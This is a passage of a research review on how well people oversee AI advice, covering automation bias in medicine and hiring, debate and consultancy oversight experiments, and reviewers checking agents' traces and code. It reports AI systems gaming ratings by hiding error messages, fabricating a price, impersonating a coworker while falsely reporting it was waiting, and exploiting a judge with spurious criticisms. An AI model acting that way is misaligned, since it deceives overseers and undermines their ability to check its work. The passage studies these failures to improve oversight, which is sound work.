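The same behaviour can produce very different percentages. Suppose an AI gives wrong advice in 20 of 100 cases, and a reviewer working alone would be right in 15 of those 20. With the advice, she abandons the right answer in six of the 15, and she still gets the other five wrong. Her rate of following wrong advice could be any of these:

- 6%, if the researchers divide the six reversals by all 100 cases
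- 30%, if they divide by the 20 cases with wrong advice
- 40%, if they divide by the 15 cases she would have got right

If they report only how often she was wrong when the AI was wrong, the figure is 55%, because it includes the five mistakes she would have made anyway.

The experiments use several of these measures.

| Experiment | Headline result | What it is a share of | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
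| Kahn and colleagues | 3.9% and 9.0% switched to a wrong answer | All easier trials with an AI | Own answer moments earlier |
| Rosbach and colleagues | 7% went from right to wrong | All AI-supported assessments | Own answer at least two weeks earlier |
| Taib and colleagues | Detection fell from 71% to 39% | Cancers the AI missed | Own answer six weeks earlier |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 20% to 46% correct | Mammograms with wrong suggestions | None without advice |
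| Qazi and colleagues | Score of 73% instead of 85% | All six cases, three with wrong advice | Physicians with unaltered advice |

The pathologists' 7% would be much higher if it counted only assessments where the AI's advice was wrong. If the AI was on the wrong side of the threshold for five of the 20 images, for example, the 38 reversals came from at most 140 assessments, a rate of at least 27%. The screening readers' result is closest to the third measure, since they lost about 45% of the detections they had made alone. There are real differences between the experiments, but the pathologists were probably not six times as resistant to bad advice as the screening readers.

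The cadets and the public also had to commit to an answer just before they heard the advice, which may have made them harder to sway. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025), a review of experiments on AI-assisted analysis, reports that people relied more on AI when they saw its recommendation before forming their own view.

How often the AI is wrong also affects how many of its errors people catch. The advice was wrong in 12 of the 40 main cases in the first mammography experiment, 28 of 60 in the second, and half of the cases given to the physicians who received errors. People who notice that many errors may become more suspicious than they would be at work. In the chemical plant experiments, reviewers checked a reliable system less and so caught fewer of its errors. The share of wrong advice that people follow could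 therefore be higher in practice than in these experiments, even though wrong advice would be much rarer.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes a randomised trial with more than 100,000 women in Sweden. Screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the usual reading by two radiologists, and both methods correctly cleared the same proportion of healthy women. Sánchez rates the evidence that reliance on AI harms clinicians' performance as weaker, because it comes from single studies or studies with limited designs. The two kinds of result are compatible, because an AI can make radiologists more likely to miss the cancers it misses and still help them find more cancers in total.

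### Experts and crowd workers

Many experiments on AI advice recruit crowd workers, who do short online tasks for small payments. Ziadeh and Knoche argue that this exaggerates automation bias. Nine of the studies they reviewed found the bias and four did not. Of those that found it, five used crowd workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Two used people with relevant expertise but gave them tasks unlike their work. Three tested experts on tasks close to their real jobs and found much weaker evidence of bias. All four studies that found no bias also tested experts on realistic tasks.

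This count of studies does not compare how large the effects were, and its three subgroups add up to ten rather than nine. Many of the studies that found bias also asked people to predict the future, which is harder than judging something in front of them, so the pattern may reflect the tasks as much as the people.

The mammography results show that expertise and a familiar task do not always keep the effect small. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) provides some evidence against attributing such results to low effort in experiments, where no patient's health depends on the answers. The researchers offered some of their 227 professional radiologists a chance of a $120 bonus for accuracy, which made no significant difference to the results. The radiologists were also about as accurate as those who had originally read the same X-rays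 for real patients.

### What radiologists know that the AI does not

Agarwal and colleagues designed their experiment to find out what a human adds to an AI's prediction. The radiologists saw every patient's chest X-ray. For some patients they also saw the AI's estimate of how likely each condition was, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI was trained only on X-rays, so its estimates did not take into account the history, which included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results.

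A patient's medical history can change what an image means. A cloudy patch on an X-ray may be fluid, pus or blood. If the patient has a persistent cough, pneumonia is a likely cause, but without one, cancer becomes more likely.

The researchers compared each answer with the combined judgment of five chest specialists, since no definitive test exists for most of these conditions. Clinical history brought the radiologists' answers 4% closer to that standard. The AI's predictions did not improve their answers on average, even though the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. An ideal combination of the two would have been more accurate than 86% of them.

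The radiologists moved their answers noticeably towards the AI's predictions, but the help and harm roughly cancelled out. Confident predictions that a condition was absent improved their answers, and uncertain predictions made them worse. The predictions also improved the answers of radiologists who had been unsure, and worsened the answers of those who had been confident, and usually right, that a condition was absent.

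To find out why the predictions sometimes did harm, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how the radiologists combined the two sources:

log(final odds) = b × log(L) + d × log(own odds)

"Own odds" are the odds of disease the radiologist would give without the AI. L is how many times more likely the AI's prediction is if the disease is present than if it is absent. An ideal reasoner has b = d = 1 and calculates L taking into account what she has already seen in the X-ray.

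The radiologists departed from this ideal in two ways. They gave the AI too little weight compared with their own judgment (b was less than d), which the researchers call automation neglect. They also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own, although both came partly from the same image. This is a form of the correlation neglect described earlier.

In an invented example, a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. The AI's prediction is four times as likely when the disease is present as when it is absent, and she gives it half the proper weight (b = ½, d = 1).

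| | Ideal answer | Her answer |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's evidence is all new to her | 50% | 33% |
| The AI reacted only to a shadow she has already considered | 20% | 33% |

She adjusts her judgment too little in the first case and too much in the second because she does not distinguish between them. Counting the same shadow twice can make her decisions worse than they were without the AI. Underweighting the AI's advice could not do so on its own, since she would still adjust in the right direction, but not far enough.

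People can therefore undervalue an AI in general and still follow some of its wrong advice. Sánchez describes another sign of undervaluation. In a randomised trial of the language model GPT-4, physicians with access to the model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 92%.

Given these mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases are best left either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its prediction. If radiologists correctly combined the AI's prediction with their own judgment, many more cases would benefit from using both.

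### A fault the overseers knew about

All the results so far concern case-level errors. The pathologists' AI had a model-level weakness, since its developers had trained it on only one of the three image collections in the test. But Rosbach and colleagues measured how much experts relied on its estimates, not whether anyone noticed where it tended to fail.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied how people respond when told about a systematic fault. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Each professional made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic and played a game that tested whether they would repay money.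 The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

About a third of the professionals decided without AI advice. Another third had recommendations from a "fair" AI that did not use gender or nationality. The rest had recommendations from a "generic" AI that used both, and favoured men strongly and Germans less so. The researchers told this last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate. For each recommendation, the screen also showed how many points the AI had given the applicant for gender and nationality, so the fault was visible.

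The professionals followed the generic AI about as often as the fair one. Those who decided alone tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared but the preference for Germans remained. With the generic AI, the professionals favoured men and Germans.

They did this without following the AI very closely. Gaudeul and colleagues found that participants followed 55% of its recommendations, compared with the roughly 50% expected if they had ignored it completely. Even this small difference can lead to discriminatory hiring. If a biased AI recommends the man in each of 1,000 pairs of equally good candidates, and overseers with no preference of their own follow it 55% of the time, they will hire 550 men and 450 women, even though 45% of their decisions went against the AI.

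The experiment shows that knowing about a fault may not be enough to correct it, but not whether the professionals would have discovered the fault themselves. They also had a financial reason not to correct it, because they were paid for choosing applicants who performed well, not for treating applicants equally. The generic AI was more accurate than the fair one on the applicants' data (about 91% compared with 85%), and most participants would have earned more by always following either AI.

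In later interviews and workshops, 13 of the professionals described similar pressures at work. They saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, even when these conflicted with their own view of fairness. They asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI and said they rarely learned whether decisions made with its help had turned out well.

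## Experiments in which people judge an AI's answer about a text they cannot see

The radiologists and pathologists could have checked the AI's advice against the images on their screens. Some alignment researchers study reviewers who never see the underlying data. They show a person arguments about a story from advisers who have read it, but not the story itself, and ask which of two answers to a question about the story is correct. The advisers stand in for future AI systems that know things their supervisors cannot check. Researchers call the problem of supervising such systems scalable oversight.

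In this research, the reviewer is usually called the judge. In consultancy, the judge hears from one adviser, who may be defending the wrong answer. In debate, two advisers defend opposite answers. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is the judge in a consultancy. The insurance clerk is worse off than these judges because the clerk cannot ask the claims system questions.

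### How the experiments work

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, recruited 19 people, most of them from New York University's debate team, to serve as both advisers and judges. A debate went as follows:

1. The researchers chose a question about a science fiction story of about 28,000 characters. Most earlier readers had got the question wrong when they had 45 seconds with the story, and all had got it right when they had unlimited time.
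2. The judge saw the question, the correct answer and a tempting wrong one, and gave a probability for each. Judges could almost never guess the answer, and in 91% of debates they started between 45% and 55%.
3. Two advisers, who had the whole story, each wrote up to 750 characters in defence of the answer they had drawn. Up to 250 of those characters could be quotations. The software highlighted passages copied word for word from the story, so the judge knew that these were genuine. Anything else an adviser wrote could be false.
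4. The judge revised the probabilities, and then either stopped or asked for another round, with questions or comments for the advisers.

In a consultancy, the steps were the same, but there was only one adviser, who was randomly assigned the right or the wrong answer and could write twice as much per round.

Judges earned a score of log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the probability they finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of extra rounds they asked for. With no extra rounds, a judge who stops at 50% scores −1, and one who stops at 90% scores −0.15 if the answer they favored is right and −3.3 if it is wrong. The score therefore penalizes overconfidence heavily and extra rounds slightly.

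This is close to output-only review, but the judges also saw certified quotations from the story. The advisers chose the quotations, which covered about 3.5% of the story in a debate and 5.8% in a consultancy.

### Accuracy with and without the story

The earliest results were discouraging. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, gave 194 online workers 90 seconds with a story of about 5,000 words, too little time to read it. On the largest group of questions, workers were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone and 73.3% when they also had short excerpts chosen to support each answer. Adding written arguments for both answers did not improve accuracy further, and workers were right 71.7% of the time.

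The people who wrote those arguments had not seen each other's work, so *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi et al., 2022) added a round of counter-arguments. Accuracy was still about the same with arguments as without them.

Michael and colleagues then hid the story completely and let the judge decide how long to continue. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used a similar design with language models as the advisers. For each argument, the model wrote 16 versions, and the software kept the one another model rated most persuasive. The human judges were 21 people the researchers had trained and selected.

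| Advisers and judges | No adviser | One adviser | Two opposing advisers | Full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human advisers and judges | Not measured | 74% | 84% | 92.5% (estimate) |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 advisers, human judges | Not measured | 80% | 78% | 92.5% (estimate) |
| Khan and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo advisers, human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% | 89% (earlier study) |
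| Khan and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo advisers, AI judges | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

In both studies, human judges were ten percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy, except when the advisers were GPT-4 models that quoted little and often repeated themselves. The human judges in the third row seem to have done almost as well as people who had read the story. But the readers' 89% comes from an earlier study with a broader set of questions, and Khan and colleagues expect that readers would have scored higher on the questions in their study.

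Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, repeated the comparison on nine tasks with AI judges only. In the three tasks with a hidden article, every judge, including the weakest, did best when it was allowed to read the article instead of relying on stronger models' arguments about it. In the tasks with nothing hidden, debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, also found that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can see the story, which they take as a sign that some of the benefit comes from retrieving evidence rather than from better checking.

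### How a wrong adviser wins

Human consultants who defended a wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time, so judges detected 60% of the errors. Judges were right in 74% of all consultancies. If consultants defended right and wrong answers equally often, judges rejected about 12% of the correct answers. That gives a sensitivity of about 1.4, close to that of the clerk who caught 30 of 50 wrong denials.

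GPT-4 was much less convincing when it argued for wrong answers. Judges caught 87% of them but also rejected 26% of its correct answers. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges easily spot clumsy lies but can still suspect a lie when they haven't caught one.

The skilled consultants misled judges mainly by leaving out evidence. In 52% of the human consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. Khan and colleagues reported 74% for their AI consultants. A consultant can quote only genuine passages that seem to support the wrong answer and never mention the one that refutes it. If the judge asks for contrary evidence, the consultant may offer none. An honest consultant would have none to give either, so the judge learns little from the reply.

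In a debate, the opponent has a strong incentive to quote the missing passage. Judges often decided wrongly because the honest side had failed to quote it, which happened in 46% of the wrong decisions in the human debates and 67% in the AI debates. Questions from the judge seem to help less than an informed opponent does. Khan and colleagues found that human judges who could question the debaters were no more accurate than those who only read the transcript.

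Hearing both sides may help a judge more than having them debate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) had an AI judge read two consultants who defended opposite answers without responding to each other. On hard questions, the judge's accuracy was 56.7% with one consultant, 62.0% with two and 65.7% with a debate. On easy questions, the judge was as accurate with two consultants as with a debate.

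All these results depend on the certified quotations. When Khan and colleagues removed them in a test with an AI judge, the judge's accuracy fell because advisers with the wrong answer could lie more easily. Explanations attached to insurance recommendations usually have no certified quotations.

### Advisers who are usually right

Few organisations would deploy an adviser who is wrong half the time, useful as one is for an experiment. If the adviser were wrong only 5% of the time, the judges who faced human consultants would, like the clerk, be right less often than someone who accepted every answer.

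Kenton and colleagues also considered a more realistic case, in which the AI defended only the answer it would have chosen itself. On the hidden-article tasks, it chose correctly 88% of the time, and the AI judges usually accepted its answer whether it was right or wrong. When the AI faced an opponent, the judges caught many more of its wrong answers but also rejected more of its right ones. Their overall accuracy on these tasks was higher without the opponent.

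In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave each of 192 participants four questions and an AI that answered exactly three of them correctly. The questions covered law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. No text was hidden, but few participants had the knowledge to check the answers. They knew the AI was right most of the time, and they could question it for as long as they liked. They were right 55% of the time before talking to it and 71% afterwards, while the AI alone scored 75%.

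Each of the 192 participants faced one question that the AI had got wrong when the researchers asked it directly. Of these participants, 72 answered it correctly, a detection rate of 37.5%. The overall accuracy implies that participants rejected about 18% of the AI's correct answers, so their sensitivity (d′) was only about 0.6. This slightly overstates their ability to detect errors, because in 20 of the 72 cases the AI switched to the right answer during the conversation. In most of the other 52, the participant drew out contradictions or pieced the answer together by asking in several ways.

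Half the participants first read the AI's arguments for both answers. This group did better on the questions the AI got wrong, though not significantly better overall. They also moved less towards the AI's answers in general, and did not resist its wrong answers significantly more than its right ones. The arguments may therefore have made them more cautious about accepting any of the AI's answers, more than they made them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

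In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, people researched an AI's answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones. Being able to look things up did not protect them from error, much as the drug reference had not protected the medical students.

### Human judges in 2025 and 2026

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested whether debate can correct people who start with a mistaken view. People judged claims about COVID-19 in 448 debates and 448 consultancies (sessions with a single adviser). They were more accurate after debates than after consultancies, whether they had started with mainstream or sceptical views. Among people with mainstream views who were wrong both before and after, confidence rose about twice as much with a consultancy as with a debate.

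*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used a much more capable adviser, Claude Opus 4.5. Its 507 participants judged claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, and about half began with a false general belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who talked to one adviser.

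This is weaker support for debate than it looks. The gap between the final accuracies, 57.6% and 48.8%, could easily be due to chance, because the published percentages imply groups of only about 90 and 80 people. The debate group also happened to start well below 50%, so its members would have improved by simply guessing again. Combining several people's votes after a debate, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate with each other gave no further improvement.

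Results for AI judges are mixed. In the same study, debate made GPT-5.2 significantly more accurate, while Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell, though not significantly. Elasky and colleagues found that adding a critic helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. One critique gave almost all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

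These newer human studies did not hide a text, so the best figures for people judging without the data still come from the story experiments, which used advisers from 2023 and 2024. Khan and colleagues found that AI judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive, but more accurate as debaters became more persuasive. So a person facing a single current model without the data might do worse than 78%, at least if the model were trying to win the argument.

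### Training on what the evaluator believes

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains an AI on people's ratings, so a judge's mistakes also affect what the AI learns. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of this process, in which the AI argues for whatever answer it has and the rater cannot check that answer.

In 2024, Leon Lang and colleagues analysed what such training does under partial observability, when evaluators see only part of what the AI did. In their theory, someone who makes an observation o, such as reading a report, has a belief B(ξ | o) about how likely each possible course of events ξ is. The rating is the value she expects:

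rating(o) = Σ B(ξ | o) × G(ξ)

The sum is over all possible courses of events ξ, and G(ξ) is how good ξ would really be for her. If her beliefs match the AI's behaviour, the average rating equals the average true value. But training changes the AI's behaviour, and her beliefs may stay the same.

Suppose an AI settles insurance claims overnight and a supervisor reads only its reports. The supervisor assumes that the AI mentions its failures, so she thinks a claim with a clean report has a 95% chance of being settled correctly, and one with a reported error has no chance. In one version, the AI reports every failure. In another, it spends some of its effort on removing error messages, and so settles fewer claims correctly. These numbers are invented:

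| | Reports failures | Removes error messages |
|---|---|---|
| Claims settled correctly | 80% | 70% |
| Claims with a clean report | 80% | 100% |
| Average rating (believed chance of success) | 76% | 95% |

Training on the ratings favours the second version, although it does worse work. The supervisor now detects none of its failures. The AI need not intend to deceive her, since removing the messages earns a higher rating. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. They also describe overjustification, in which an AI gives up some real performance to show the evaluator how well it is doing.

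Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe an early real example. Researchers were training a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, and evaluators watched it on video. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but seemed, from the camera's angle, to be holding it, so the evaluators rewarded the wrong behaviour.

Wen and colleagues (2024) found a similar effect with language models. After they trained models on human approval, evaluators with limited time or expertise were more likely to accept wrong answers and faulty programs. The evaluators overestimated the models' performance, so a developer who looked only at approval would have thought the models had improved.

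### Correcting for the evaluator's beliefs

Lang and Forré propose using the evaluator's mistake instead of trying to prevent it. A developer who knows what the evaluator believes happened can treat her rating as a rating of that behaviour rather than of the actual behaviour.

Their theory describes behaviour by its features, such as whether the hand grasped the ball. Each feature ω has a value R_ω to the evaluator. The strength of the feature is λ_ω in reality and ε_ω in her belief:

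true value = Σ λ_ω R_ω

rating = Σ ε_ω R_ω

Suppose she gives a hovering hand 10 points because she is sure it has grasped the ball. Then ε is 1 and the rating is 10, so R must be 10. But λ is actually 0, so the true value of hovering is 0. Ordinary training would reward hovering with 10 points, while the corrected version gives hovering nothing and rewards grasping.

This works only if her beliefs vary enough. If she always assumes that a grasped ball is also undamaged, her 10 points might be for the grasp, the ball's condition or both, so her ratings cannot show how she would rate a ball that the hand had grasped but crushed. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the beliefs she forms across all her observations cover, in a mathematical sense, every combination of features that can occur.

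The developer also needs an accurate account of the supervisor's beliefs, which nobody has in practice. Lang and Forré show that a broader model can replace an exact model of those beliefs, as long as it can represent everything the exact model can and leaves no ambiguity. They suggest building it from the internal representations of large AI models, but have not tried this. Their method also requires the training system to have data on what really happened, so the developer of the claims system needs the files even if the supervisor does not see them.

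### Optimisation against reviewers

If training removes the errors that reviewers notice, a growing share of the remaining errors will be ones that reviewers miss. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, makes this argument about AI systems that do alignment research.

Reviewers can catch a smaller share of an AI's errors after training, even if the training makes the AI better. Suppose an AI makes two kinds of error, and reviewers catch 80% of the first kind and 10% of the second. This share falls if training removes most of the first kind and leaves the second as common as before.

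| Per 100 answers | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that are easy to catch | 10 | 1 |
| Errors that are hard to catch | 10 | 10 |
| Errors caught | 9 | 1.8 |
| Error detection rate | 45% | 16% |
| Errors that get through | 11 | 9.2 |

The reviewers are as skilled as before, and they miss slightly fewer errors. But a developer who measured their detection rate before training would now greatly overestimate it. If answers with hidden errors also earn higher ratings, as in the overnight claims example, training will make those errors more common, and reviewers may miss more errors than they did before training.

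The errors that remain after such training are a fault of the model as a whole, like those of the code-writing model whose raters shared a blind spot. The same reviewers are unlikely to notice the pattern, however many cases they see.

One response is to train the AI against an opponent. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. When the judge saw only the solutions, its approval kept rising while the share of correct solutions fell after an early peak, and its verdicts became less and less related to whether the solutions were correct. When the same model also learned to criticise its own solutions, and the judge read the criticism, the verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy then peaked at 74.7% and did not decline afterwards. The peak was 72.6%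 without the critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded only correct answers.

The result is evidence against the idea that optimisation always defeats a weaker reviewer, but the judge was an AI and a program could check the answers to the problems. In early trials, the critic also learned to exploit the judge by writing longer and longer criticisms, and it won almost every time until the researchers limited the length of the criticisms. Kenton and colleagues report that in a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), solutions improved while the critic learned to win with spurious objections. The UK researchers consider such methods leading candidates for a solution, but warn that even correct pieces of research can together lead to an overconfident judgment that a system is safe.

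## Studies of people checking AI-written drafts, code and agents' work

The judges in the story experiments chose between two answers to one question. People at work often review something longer, such as a letter, a program or the results of a task that an AI agent has done. An agent is an AI system that can take actions, such as browsing websites or editing files, as well as answer questions. A page of its writing may contain thirty claims, and the data behind them may be spread over a patient's record or twenty websites. The reviewer can usually open those data, but checking everything could take longer than doing the task, so the threshold beyond which checking a draft is no longer worthwhile applies here too.

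### Reviewing what a web agent did

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people who reviewed the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. While it works, Magentic-UI displays a trace, a running record of its plan and actions with screenshots of the pages it visited. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

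In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once. They could read the trace, watch the browser live and take control of it. Even so, many of the finished results were wrong:

| Task | Wrong results |
|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in an online shopping cart | 1 of 9 |
| List all the tuna appetizers on a recipe website | 5 of 10 |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

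In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and made one up. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of those three found the right answer. In the failed pizza attempt, the trace listed three items as added when the cart held only two, and the participant believed the trace.

Some of these results were wrong because participants noticed a problem but let it pass. One noticed that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway. Another saw that a recipe was missing but thought the list was good enough.

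Participants found the trace long and repetitive, so the second study tried three kinds of summary. This time, participants judged whether finished answers were correct, and they could still read the full trace.

| Summary | What it showed | Wrong answers recognised | Correct answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's steps in order | 39% | 92% |
| Citations | A written justification linked to screenshots | 52% | 83% |
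| Specification | What the answer had to satisfy, and what the agent had assumed | 65% | 100% |

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake, because an agent can follow a sensible plan, visit the right page and still misread the price. The specification had the best figures in both columns, so it did not simply make people more suspicious. But each summary was tested on a different set of three tasks, and the specification's tasks may have been easier to judge.

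For the third study, the researchers built the specification into a new interface, which marked each requirement with a green tick, a question mark or a red cross and linked it to the relevant part of the trace. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the standard trace and four with the new interface. Half the answers were wrong, and participants could search the web freely. They judged 72.9% of answers correctly with the standard trace and 77.1% with the new interface.

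The published averages are detailed enough to work out where that small difference came from:

| | Standard trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers detected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when detecting a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The error detection rate was 54% in both conditions. The whole gain in accuracy came from two fewer false rejections, which could easily be chance. People found errors faster with the new interface, but when they missed an error, they were much more confident in their judgment. The ticks may have contributed to this. The researchers had set them by hand to match the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met also got a green tick.

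### What a careful reader could find in a trace

Better displays can help reviewers find an error only if the agents' record contains evidence of it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, looked for such evidence in the complete records of 95 failed tasks, most of them questions that teams of AI agents had tried to answer. In 72% of the failures, evidence contradicting the error appeared in the record before the task ended. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on it.

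In the other 28%, nothing in the record contradicted the error, so a reviewer would have to know the truth already or consult another source to catch it. The figures are rough because a language model annotated the records, with one instance per record.

A reviewer who reads only the end of a record may also miss the original error. The typical error occurred about a fifth of the way through the task, and the failure became visible two thirds of the task's length later.

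Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, where to find some files. The agent changed the name on its chat account to "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and reported for the next 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A supervisor who read only those reports would have thought Alex was slow to answer.

### Code that passes its tests

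Reviewers of computer code can miss errors even when they have all the information they need to find them. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and visibly failed an automatic check in two others. In the remaining two, the code had a silent defect: it passed the check but broke one of the task's requirements.

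Participants could read the requirements and the code, run the code on their own examples, and question the agent. They knew the automatic check covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with usable results. In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect.

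In one task, the program had to add up each member's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's code left out the refunds. Running the task's example would not necessarily reveal this. A participant could find the error by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should total zero.

The researchers traced how far participants got with each defect:

| Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic check alone | 6 |
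| Made only general checks, such as asking the agent to check its code | 23 |
| Tested for a specific problem, but not the one the code had | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect without recognising it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Participants therefore recognised 32 of the 71 defects (45%). For 34 of the 39 defects they missed, they had never produced the evidence that would have exposed the defect. In the spacecraft experiments, by contrast, more than half of the students who followed a wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed. Those students had learned which readings went with which fault, whereas the programmers had to think of the right test themselves.

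The detection rate depended heavily on the defect. Nine of 12 participants fixed the refund error, but only one of 12 fixed a scheduling program that merged two classes when one began exactly as the other ended. The 39% is an average over six planted defects, so it is not an estimate of how many errors people would catch in ordinary code. It also does not measure how often participants distrusted correct code.

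Participants with better Python skills fixed more defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no significant difference. Participants spent nearly twice as long on tasks where they fixed the defect (10.8 minutes, compared with 5.8), but they must have spent some of that time on the repair.

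After three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had done. The share of silent defects that participants fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely to make extra checks than before, but their checks were better targeted. One participant had begun to suspect a trap in the series of tasks, rather than a problem in a particular piece of code. Practice may also have helped.

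A visible failure may have made people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. In the spacecraft experiments, by contrast, students who had seen the aid fail once kept checking thoroughly for the rest of the session.

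### Doctors editing an AI's messages

Some doctors now answer patients' online messages by editing AI-written drafts. In a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinical sites worked through 18 patient messages, each with an AI-written draft reply. According to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a summary of the study, the researchers examined the doctors' edits to see whether they had removed the errors before "sending" the replies.

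Four of the drafts contained planted errors. MedStar Health's *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare*, an account by the researchers' own institution, lists them:

- a typographical error
- outdated advice about vaccination
- a misstatement of how urgent the risk of a blood clot was
- a failure to mention possible diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes that needs urgent treatment

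The doctors missed about two thirds of the errors. Only one of the 20 caught all four, so the other 19 each sent at least one faulty reply.

The doctors could see the patient's message and the draft, and they had to check the draft mainly against their own medical knowledge. A doctor who knows the current vaccination advice can recognise an outdated sentence, but to notice that a draft omits ketoacidosis, the doctor has to think of the condition unprompted. With 20 doctors and one error of each type, the experiment is too small to rank the types by difficulty. It also did not compare these doctors with others who wrote their own replies, who might have made mistakes too.

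Shryock (2026), in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*, reports on a Dartmouth study of 146,000 online conversations between patients and their primary care doctors. The researchers measured how closely AI replies matched what doctors would write, and found that the drafts often created more editing work than they saved. Doctors who use such drafts to save time therefore have a reason to edit them lightly.

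### Doctors reviewing an AI's interview with a patient

An AI can also collect the information that the reviewer relies on. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested a Google system called g-AMIE, which interviews patients by text but is not allowed to give them medical advice. It then writes a medical note with a proposed diagnosis and treatment plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A doctor reviews the case and decides whether to send the message.

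The researchers used actors to play patients in 60 scenarios. The 20 reviewing doctors had a median of 12 years' experience and could see:

- the full transcript of the interview
- the note, which they could edit
- the draft message, which they could also edit

The reviewing doctors could not question or examine the patient themselves, but they could ask for a follow-up consultation instead of sending the message. For comparison, human clinicians working under the same restrictions also interviewed the same actors. The doctors did not know whether an AI or a person had done an interview.

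They sent g-AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of scenarios. Other doctors, who knew the true diagnosis, compared the notes before and after editing. The edits improved the quality of the diagnosis in four of the 60 scenarios, made it worse in 13 and left it about the same in the other 43.

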